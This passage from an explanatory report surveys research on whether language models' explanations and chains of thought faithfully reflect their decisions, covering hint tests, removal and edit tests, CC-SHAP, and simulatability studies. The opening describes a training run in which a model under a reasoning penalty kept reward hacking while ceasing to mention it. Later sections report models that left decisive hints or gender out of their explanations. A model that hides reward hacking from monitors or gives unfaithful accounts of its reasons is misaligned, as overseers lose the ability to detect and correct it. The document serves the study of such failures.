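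If those signs fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that cheating fell by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

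Leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to keep it informative. Astra became much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why.

### Is an explanation that omits the hint false?

In the case of the branch manager's note, the model attributed its decision to the applicant's debts. That may be partly true, since the note may have changed the decision only because the debts had already made it close. The test shows that the explanation left out something decisive, but to find out whether the debts mattered too, the lender has to change them and run the model again.

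*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short text has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models, and in every setting at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed. They then ran two other tests on the chains that failed.

One experiment replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them. Another experiment made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. For one of the models, at least half of the testable chains of thought contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

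These results show that the text affected the answer, but not that it accurately explained why the model chose that answer. A model may invent an argument for the Hohokam that then influences its answer, in which case deleting the argument would change the answer.

An unmentioned hint can change the answer in two ways. In the first, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes, the chain of thought stays almost the same but the answer changes, so the hint has bypassed the written reasoning. In the second, the hint biases the reasoning itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that this bias might build up gradually, without any single sentence revealing it. For example, the model might describe the debts a little more harshly at each step until refusal seems natural. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints act partly through the chain of thought. A reader could then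 follow the reasoning to the answer without learning that a hint had influenced it.

Their evidence that omissions are often just a matter of selection is weaker. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma and the professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90 percent with 16 responses. But if each response independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

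1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.89

A customer who reads one explanation would still miss the hint 87 percent of the time. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50 percent. Extra responses made little difference for any model when the hint was in metadata or black squares.

How much an omission matters depends on why someone is reading the explanation. It is tolerable for an engineer who wants to know whether the model considered the debt ratio, but not for an auditor checking whether an applicant's name influenced the decision, because the explanation might leave out that influence. A high disclosure rate for planted hints would only partly reassure the auditor, since a hint such as a professor's opinion is more conspicuous than a name, which is one field among many.

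### When models stop following hints

The test only works if the hint changes the model's answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that better models will stop following hints, which they call the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." They prefer to measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

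A disclosure rate is imprecise when it is based on few switched answers. If a model switches to the hinted answer on only 5 of 500 questions and mentions the hint in 3 of those cases, its disclosure rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. The hint might not have caused the switches at all, since random variation alone could produce five.

The models that Young tested still switched their answers in about 34 percent of the runs with a written hint. More accurate models weren't consistently less likely to follow hints. DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.9 percent of the questions correctly without hints and followed the hints 41.2 percent of the time, while Seed-1.6-Flash answered 71.8 percent correctly and followed them 22.4 percent of the time. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results don't establish how frontier models will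 respond to hints.

Researchers could also test hints that point to the right answer on questions the model can't solve alone. The hints in Young's study all point to wrong answers, which a better model has good reason to reject, but correct hints should remain useful. They may also be a harder test of disclosure. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Another option is to study shortcuts that models discover for themselves, as Google did.

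Mayne and colleagues are right, though, that a model's resistance to hints is no evidence that its explanations are faithful. If a lender added the branch manager's note to 500 past applications and only two decisions changed, that would be reassuring about the decisions, but the lender would learn almost nothing about whether the model's remarks on debt and late payments are true.

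## Do the words a model calls important really drive its answer?

The hint test catches reasons that a model leaves out, but a firm can also test the reasons that the model gives. If the model calls certain words important, removing them should affect its answer. If it proposes an edit that it says would reverse its answer, making that edit should reverse the answer.

### Removing the words the model named

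In an invented example, a bank uses a model to sort customers' messages into complaints and other mail. The model labels one message a complaint, and when the bank asks which words mattered most, it names "waited" and "nobody answered". The bank then blacks out different words in each of several copies of the message and gives the model each copy in a new session.

| Text the model receives | Answer |
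|---|---|
| I waited two weeks for my card and nobody answered my emails | Complaint |
| I ████ two weeks for my card and ████ my emails | Complaint |
| ████ waited ████ nobody answered ████ | Complaint |
| I ████ for my card and ████ my emails | Unknown |

The second row shows that the named words weren't necessary, because "two weeks for my card" is enough to suggest a delay. The third row shows that they were sufficient, since the model gives the same answer from those words alone. The label changes only when the bank also hides "two weeks", which the model didn't name.

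Whether the explanation passes depends on what the bank asked for. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words without which nobody could determine the answer. By that standard, "waited" and "nobody answered" fail. They also told the model that words might be missing and let it answer "unknown" instead of guessing. In a variant called redaction, the model returns the text with the important words blacked out. A model could pass by blacking out everything, but Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen.

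A test that removes only the words the model named can't find important words it didn't name. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) therefore first measures which concepts in a question affect the answer most, then checks whether the explanation mentions them.

### Trying an edit that should reverse the answer

In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the model Llama 2 rejects a candidate's résumé for a senior software job. They ask it for an edit of at most five words that would make it accept the candidate, and it changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". When they give it the edited résumé in a new session, it accepts the candidate, so the explanation passes the test. The session must be new because a model that still has the request in its context might accept the candidate for that reason alone.

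The share of such edits that reverse the answer is called the flip rate, or validity. A model can achieve a high flip rate with edits that explain very little. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The label flips, but this doesn't show whether "dull" mattered more than "predictable". To find out, the tester has to make the changes one at a time.

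Asking for a smaller edit may not help. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that, on tables of data, models usually changed far more than necessary to reverse their prediction. When told to make the smallest possible change, they usually changed too little to reverse it.

The model doesn't have to find a working edit on its first attempt. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had models propose many edits at a high temperature and kept those that worked. This was 16 times faster than SHAP on average. If 40 percent of a model's edits work and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six works is

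1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.95

But trying many edits also produces flukes. Suppose the bank tries ten useless edits, and each has a 10 percent chance of coinciding with a random change in the answer. The chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. The bank should therefore rerun any edit it keeps several times.

### Comparing the answer with the explanation

The third test uses a measure called CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) propose in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They calculate Shapley values twice, once for the model's answer and once for its explanation. They argue that if the explanation is faithful, the same parts of the input should drive both. The test doesn't change the user's text or ask the model to name any words.

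The software first turns the Shapley values for each token of output into shares:

r<sub>j</sub> = φ<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> |φ<sub>i</sub>|

Here φ<sub>j</sub> is the Shapley value of input j, and the sum covers all the inputs. An input that makes the token less likely gets a negative share. The software then averages each input's shares over all the tokens of the answer, which gives a list of numbers P, and over all the tokens of the explanation, which gives a list E. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

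CC-SHAP = Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>j</sub>E<sub>j</sub> / ( √Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> × √Σ<sub>j</sub> E<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> )

The result is 1 if the inputs have the same relative influence on both, around 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the bank divides the customer's message into three phrases, and the model explains its answer with "The bank ignored the customer."

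| Phrase | Shapley value for the answer | Share for the answer (P) | Average share for the explanation (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I waited two weeks | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| for my card | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| and nobody answered my emails | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The numerator is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.34, and the denominator is about 0.50, so CC-SHAP is 0.68. The wait mattered most to the answer, but the explanation depended mainly on the unanswered emails.

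CC-SHAP can show where an answer and its explanation diverge, but it measures which inputs influenced the explanation's wording, not its meaning. If the model wrote "The length of the wait made no difference," the phrase "two weeks" would probably influence that sentence strongly, and CC-SHAP could be high even though the sentence was false. The calculation also needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't return, and took Parcalabescu and Frank about four minutes per example.

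### What the first experiments found

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but the problems they exposed in the tests still matter. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, state its confidence, and give every word an importance score. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which removes one word at a time.

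When ChatGPT gave its label before its scores, removing the words it scored highest lowered its confidence by 0.27 on average. The average drop was also 0.27 for the words LIME scored highest, and 0.20 for those occlusion scored highest. No method was best on every measure, but the methods often rated different words as important. ChatGPT's scores took much less time to produce because they came with the answer, while LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies per sentence, which took about 20 minutes.

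The tie could mean that the methods were equally good, or that the tests couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. The second looks likely, because removing words often had little or no effect on ChatGPT's number. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the number was 0.90. It stayed at 0.90 without "ever", fell to 0.80 when "greatest" was removed too, and was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. Removing a single word made no difference for 55 percent of words when ChatGPT gave the label first, and for 83 percent when it gave the scores first.

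Huang and colleagues also found signs that ChatGPT was imitating how a person would score words. It mostly used a few round numbers, and when they gave it examples with more precise scores, it tended to reuse the example's score whenever a word such as "the" came up again. Asking for scores may also have affected the labels. ChatGPT got 92 percent right when it gave only a label, 88 percent when it added scores afterwards and 85 percent when it gave the scores first. With 100 sentences, some of this difference could be chance, but a firm that adds a request for reasons to its prompt should check that its predictions haven't changed.

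Madsen and colleagues tested five downloadable models on four tasks and found that no type of explanation was reliable across them. For movie reviews, edits were the most faithful type for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon model. The larger Llama 2 model's edits worked only for movie reviews, while its word lists worked only for two other tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference, so the failures weren't due to the particular wording. The researchers proposed training models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes up this idea.

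Madsen and colleagues discarded the inputs that the models labeled incorrectly. Their results therefore don't show how faithful the explanations of wrong answers were, though engineers need those explanations most.

### Do larger models do better?

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on labeling movie reviews and on judging whether one statement follows from another (the e-SNLI task). The table shows how often the edits reversed the model's own answer when the prompt simply asked for a minimal edit.

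| Model | Billions of weights | Movie reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama | 3 | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama | 8 | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama | 70 | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen | 1.5 | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen | 3 | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen | 14 | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen | 32 | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen | 72 | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all their settings, each doubling in size went with an average increase of about 12 percentage points, but the curve flattens. Most of the improvement came by 7 or 8 billion weights, and the largest Qwen model did hardly any better than the one less than half its size. All ten models are well behind the best of late 2026, and we can't learn much from a trend toward 100 percent about models that are already close to it.

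In another version of the experiment, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those. This usually made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words that human annotators marked as evidence, but it didn't reliably make them better at changing the model's answer. On movie reviews, the largest Qwen model's flip rate fell from 94.0 to 82.9 percent, while the 8-billion-weight Llama model's rose from 79.9 to 93.5 percent. A firm that chose its prompt by how sensible the edits looked could end up with less faithful explanations.

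The size trend may not hold for other tasks and prompts. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested four of the same Qwen models on two tasks, and the flip rate did not rise with size on either. From the smallest model to the largest, the rates were 64.8, 67.2, 64.2 and 61.2 percent on e-SNLI, and 35.4, 38.4, 31.4 and 28.8 percent on sorting news by topic. The two studies used different prompts, and Kalyvas and colleagues reduced e-SNLI to a yes-or-no question while Wang and colleagues kept its three labels. It isn't clear which difference explains the different results. A firm choosing between a cheap small model and a large one should measure the flip rate on its own messages.

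Wang and colleagues mainly studied quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. On average it did little harm, lowering faithfulness by 1.5 percent for edits and 3.9 percent for written explanations. Some individual changes were much larger, though. One method of compressing the largest Llama model to 4 bits cut its CC-SHAP on e-SNLI from 0.74 to 0.28, and another raised the smaller Llama model's flip rate on news from 48.8 to 65.2 percent. They couldn't predict which combinations would make explanations less faithful, so a firm that compresses its model should test the explanations again.

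On e-SNLI, Parcalabescu and Frank found CC-SHAP scores between −0.11 and 0.18 for models from 2023 and earlier, while Wang and colleagues found much higher scores, between 0.74 and 0.88, for uncompressed models. Newer models may be more consistent, but the setups also differed. The score depends heavily on the task, too. The smallest Qwen model in the later study scored 0.84 on e-SNLI and 0.04 on common-sense questions.

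### Removal tests on recent commercial models

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, each model read 100 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot and rated their risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to extract private data. The model then named three kinds of risk as the main influences on its rating.

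To test whether each passage was necessary for the rating, the researchers removed the passages one at a time and recorded how often the rating changed. To test whether each was sufficient, they kept it, removed the other risky passages, and recorded how often the rating stayed the same.

The models' rankings correlated only moderately with the measurements, averaging 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In 25.8 percent of responses, a risk that the model hadn't named was more necessary than at least one that it had. That share is high, because a model that named only risks actually present could leave out at most one. On client records with 18 fields, where there was more to overlook, the figure was 57.6 percent. The models named jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, more often than any other risk, although harmful requests had more effect on the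 rating, possibly because the models named what sounded most serious.

Claude Sonnet 5 left out a more necessary risk in 14 percent of responses, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 31 percent. More reasoning reduced the share of GPT-5.4's responses that left out a more sufficient risk, from 25 percent without reasoning to 3 percent at the highest setting. These comparisons are somewhat noisy because Pawar and colleagues ran each altered prompt three times, so a chance change in one rating moves a score by a third.

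### Is consistency the same as faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A model could produce its answers by one process and its explanations by another, and the two could still agree. In their view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

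Any capable model has learned that "dull" is a negative word. It could name "dull" without any information about how it labeled this review and still pass the removal test, because it labels reviews much as people do. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pass in this way. The size trend could also have another explanation, since larger models may simply be better at writing positive reviews. Researchers could check this by having a different model write the edits. If those edits reversed the answer just as often, passing the test wouldn't require self-knowledge.

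The tests also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several, including the hint test, on the same 11 models. On e-SNLI, one Llama 2 model's scores ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, usually gave the same answer when its input changed, so it scored 100 percent on tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful and close to zero on tests that count a changed answer as faithful. Anyone who reports that a model's explanations are "65 percent faithful" should name the test used.

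How much this objection matters depends on the kind of claim in the explanation. If the model writes that it weighed the delay more heavily than the unanswered emails, it is describing a process, and consistent outputs can't prove that the description is true. But if it writes that it would have accepted the candidate with a computer science degree, it is predicting its own output. Regardless of how the model arrived at that prediction, we can test it by giving the model the résumé edited to include that degree.

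### Random variation and unnatural text

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests like these are reliable even as measures of behavior. They point out that a model's answers can vary randomly or shift with trivial changes, and that a model may refuse to answer when a text is full of gaps, which a careless tester could count as a changed answer. They also suspect that the model responds to patterns in model-written text, so the edited résumé might succeed partly because the model wrote the edits.

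Firms can deal with much of this. A tester can type the new degree into the original résumé instead of using the model's version, so that nothing else changes. To account for chance, the tester can repeat runs and compare the results with those from removing random words. Suppose blacking out the named words changes the label of 30 messages in 100, blacking out the same number of other words chosen at random changes 20, and running the original messages again changes 8. Then blacking out the named words changes only 10 more labels than blacking out random words does.

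The effect of unnatural text is harder to rule out. Madsen and colleagues argue that their "redacted" markers did not distort the results, because word lists and redactions gave similar results and the model had written the redactions itself. But both kinds of text contained the same markers, which could have distorted both results. Replacing words with a neutral alternative, such as "I received my card" for "I waited two weeks for my card", avoids gaps but adds new information.

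These problems can make a good explanation fail, but they don't explain every failure. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if the model still calls the message a complaint without the words it named, this can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, because the model attributed its answer to words it didn't need.

### What a business learns from a pass

Suppose the bank's model sends "Your new app has stolen my heart" to the fraud team and names "stolen" as the reason. An engineer replaces "stolen" with "won" and runs each version ten times. The original goes to the fraud team every time, and the edited message always goes to the right team. The engineer now knows what to fix, whatever happened inside the model. The check took 20 calls, far fewer than SHAP usually needs.

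The pass applies only to that message and that change. It doesn't show that "stolen" would have the same effect in another message, that no other word mattered, or that the next explanation will be true. Even at a flip rate of 94 percent, about one unchecked edit in 17 is wrong. Since a check takes little compute, the bank should test every explanation that someone will act on, and use the average rate mainly to notice when a new model or prompt has made explanations worse.

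## Does a model's explanation help others predict what it will do next?

Suppose a loan officer reads that a model refused an applicant because of three late payments. The officer will expect someone with the same income and debts but no late payments to have a better chance. If the explanation makes such predictions more accurate, the officer has learned something about how the model decides.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. Accuracy alone would make explanations look too good, because an observer can often guess the second answer from the first. The observer therefore predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues, who wanted a test that still works when models ignore planted hints, divide the improvement by the largest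 improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>)

A is the share of the observer's predictions that are correct. If an explanation raises A from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third. A rise from 90 to 95 percent is a gain of one half, since it removes half of the remaining errors. Explanations that make the observer less accurate have a negative gain.

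The result depends on which related inputs the tester chooses. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation gives their weights. This explanation doesn't help an observer predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because the observer also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Related inputs should therefore be close to the original.

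### A test of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues took their related inputs from seven datasets of real records, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, personal income, employees leaving their jobs, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. From each they drew 1,000 pairs of similar cases. The two records in a pair differed in at most two fields, except for the moral dilemmas, which they paired differently. Each of 18 models answered a yes-or-no question about the first record and explained its answer. Five models then acted as observers and predicted that model's answer for the second record.

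In one pair of employees, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that the employee had joined recently, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The second employee had been there longer and had more education, and the models' predictions differed. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer for the second employee correctly after reading its own explanation, but incorrectly after reading Claude's.

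The table shows results for some of the models. The last column is the share of explanations after which all five observers were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
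| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations helped on average for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a small downloadable model. Very small models did badly, but beyond a modest size, results showed no clear trend with size, and more reasoning effort made little difference. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the study, and these results give little reason to assume that the newer models explain themselves better.

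For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more helpful than the chain of thought and much shorter, averaging 135 words against 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is because the model is asked to give only the important factors in its explanation. The result is encouraging for customers whose provider hides the reasoning, since they can still read the explanation.

The gain varied far more between tasks than between most of the models. It averaged 42.8 percent on the diabetes task and 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where some models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4 percent, which means its explanations made observers' predictions worse. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested had gains of only 9.4 and 2.9 percent. If a model's explanations are informative about one kind of decision, a firm can't assume they will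 be as informative about another.

### Misleading explanations and random answers

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers on each side were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. In a summary on LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that the explanations never mentioned gender.

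Explanations like this one misled every observer, but the 5.8 to 15.1 percent in that category also includes cases the observers might have got wrong anyway. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used some of the ordinary facts, and most of these failures don't look like attempts to hide prejudice. On the income questions, the failures were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. On the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

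Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and considered an ideal observer who always knew each model's most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this observer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent, while the actual gain was 35.6 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Random variation accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100 percent for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma. A fully faithful explanation of a borderline case would include the fact that the answer could have gone either way, but Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that did.

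A model's stated confidence may help readers decide which of its explanations to trust. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised observers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when its stated confidence was high, 8.9 when it was medium and 2.9 when it was low. The commercial models all showed a similar difference between high and medium confidence. However, across all 18 models, stated confidence didn't indicate whether the answer was correct.

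### How much depends on the observer

Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When a model gave the same answer to both records, the observer Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 percent of the time with it. An explanation that argues for the first answer may make any reader more likely to expect that answer again. This would improve the predictions even if the reasons in the explanation were made up.

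Better observers also gained less. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, a normalized gain of 34 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, the best observer, went from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, a normalized gain of 23 percent. A loan officer who already knows how the model behaves might therefore learn less from its explanations than these averages suggest.

People may gain even less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, a volunteer might see GPT-4's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and have to predict its answer about a sports car. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4 percent without explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a normalized gain of only 5 percent. With 700 predictions in each condition, a 2-point difference could easily be chance.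 Their average confidence was also higher with explanations, rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. They struggled when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that it would call police work dangerous.

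Hong and Roth also used language models as observers, and the models' accuracy rose much more, by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of this gain may have come from the explanations making them more willing to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time. This is also a reason to be cautious about Mayne and colleagues' results, since all their observers were models. GPT-4 is an old model and the human study was small, so it is still unclear how much people learn from current models' explanations.

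### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

A model could write a helpful explanation without any self-knowledge, just as it could name "dull" as the decisive word in a review. To test whether another model could explain the answers equally well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family.

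| Family explained | Gain from own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that a model's own explanation helped more than an outside model's in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the outside model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the value seems to come from spelling out reasons that any capable model could infer from the input and the answer. Language models learn from similar text and often weigh facts in similar ways, so an outside model's guess is usually good.

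A high gain therefore shows that readers can use the explanations to predict ordinary decisions, but it is only weak evidence that they describe how the model actually works. This matters when the real reason for a decision is strange. If the lender's model marks an applicant down because of a missing comma, an outsider would not guess the reason, and an advantage of 2 to 4 points gives little assurance that the model's own explanation would include it.

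The small advantage could have several sources. A model that reasons before answering can reread its reasoning, although the Gemma models don't do this and still had an advantage. Models may also have learned facts about their own behavior in training, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. And since every outsider came from a different model family, the experiment can't distinguish self-knowledge from similarity to the model that gave the answer.

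The most ambitious interpretation is the privileged access hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, defines it as the hypothesis that a model can draw on its internal calculations to explain itself in ways that nobody could reliably reconstruct from its behavior. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested a simple version by training models to predict, without writing any reasoning first, properties of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets kept out of training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

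Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on examples of how Llama 3.1 70B behaved. Llama, trained on the same examples, predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions about itself changed too. But the models failed on harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a story they would write.

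Even when a model predicts its own behavior correctly, that doesn't show that it knows its reasons. It could work out its answer internally and then report whether that answer is an even number, much as people can tell which dish they would order without knowing why they like it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection, that a model might predict itself better than another model does merely because the two differ in training data or learning tendencies.

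Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about their reasons more directly. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. For each character, they drew random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training examples. In new sessions, the researchers used the models' choices to infer the weights they were actually using, and separately asked the models to state those weights.

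The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the mini version, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Versions without this training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports weren't just guesses about what most people want in a condo. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the mini version.

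This is the best evidence here that a model can describe its own decision rules, but the rules were simple weighted sums. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, since learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way. A firm that needs the weights can also get them by fitting a regression to the model's choices, as the researchers did to check the models' answers.

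In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to state whether removing a planted hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The trained copy got both right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9 percent for Qwen3-8B without the training.

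Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that similarity between models matters more than self-knowledge, although the previous result looks like a large advantage for self-knowledge. The task was to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B represent. The earlier Llama 3 8B did this about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. Models did better when their internal activity resembled that of the model they were explaining.

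A later experiment with more realistic cases found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and test its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained two small models to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. Each learned from examples of its own behavior and, separately, from examples of the other's, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did. Any privileged access models have doesn't seem to help much with the questions a firm would ask.

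### Can training make explanations more faithful?

Developers might be able to train models to explain themselves better whether or not the models have any special access, but nobody has a collection of true explanations to train them on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, uses attribution scores instead. For each text, the researchers scored the words by removing them one at a time, then trained the model to name the top-scoring word, black it out, or replace it to reverse the answer.

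In tests of two older models on three tasks with three styles of explanation, faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 combinations. When the task was to judge the sentiment of short messages, blacking out the words the smaller model named changed its answer 30.0 percent of the time, up from 12.0 percent. The larger model's edits worked 59.5 percent of the time, up from 30.3 percent. Training the models on the tasks' correct answers didn't have this effect.

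The gains carried over between styles, so a model that had learned to name the decisive word also got better at replacing it. The models also showed signs of improvement on new tasks and in explanations of several words, though not in every case. But the method can't do better than its targets. Blacking out even the most influential word changed the smaller model's answer in only 34.2 percent of the sentiment examples, because most answers depend on more than one word.

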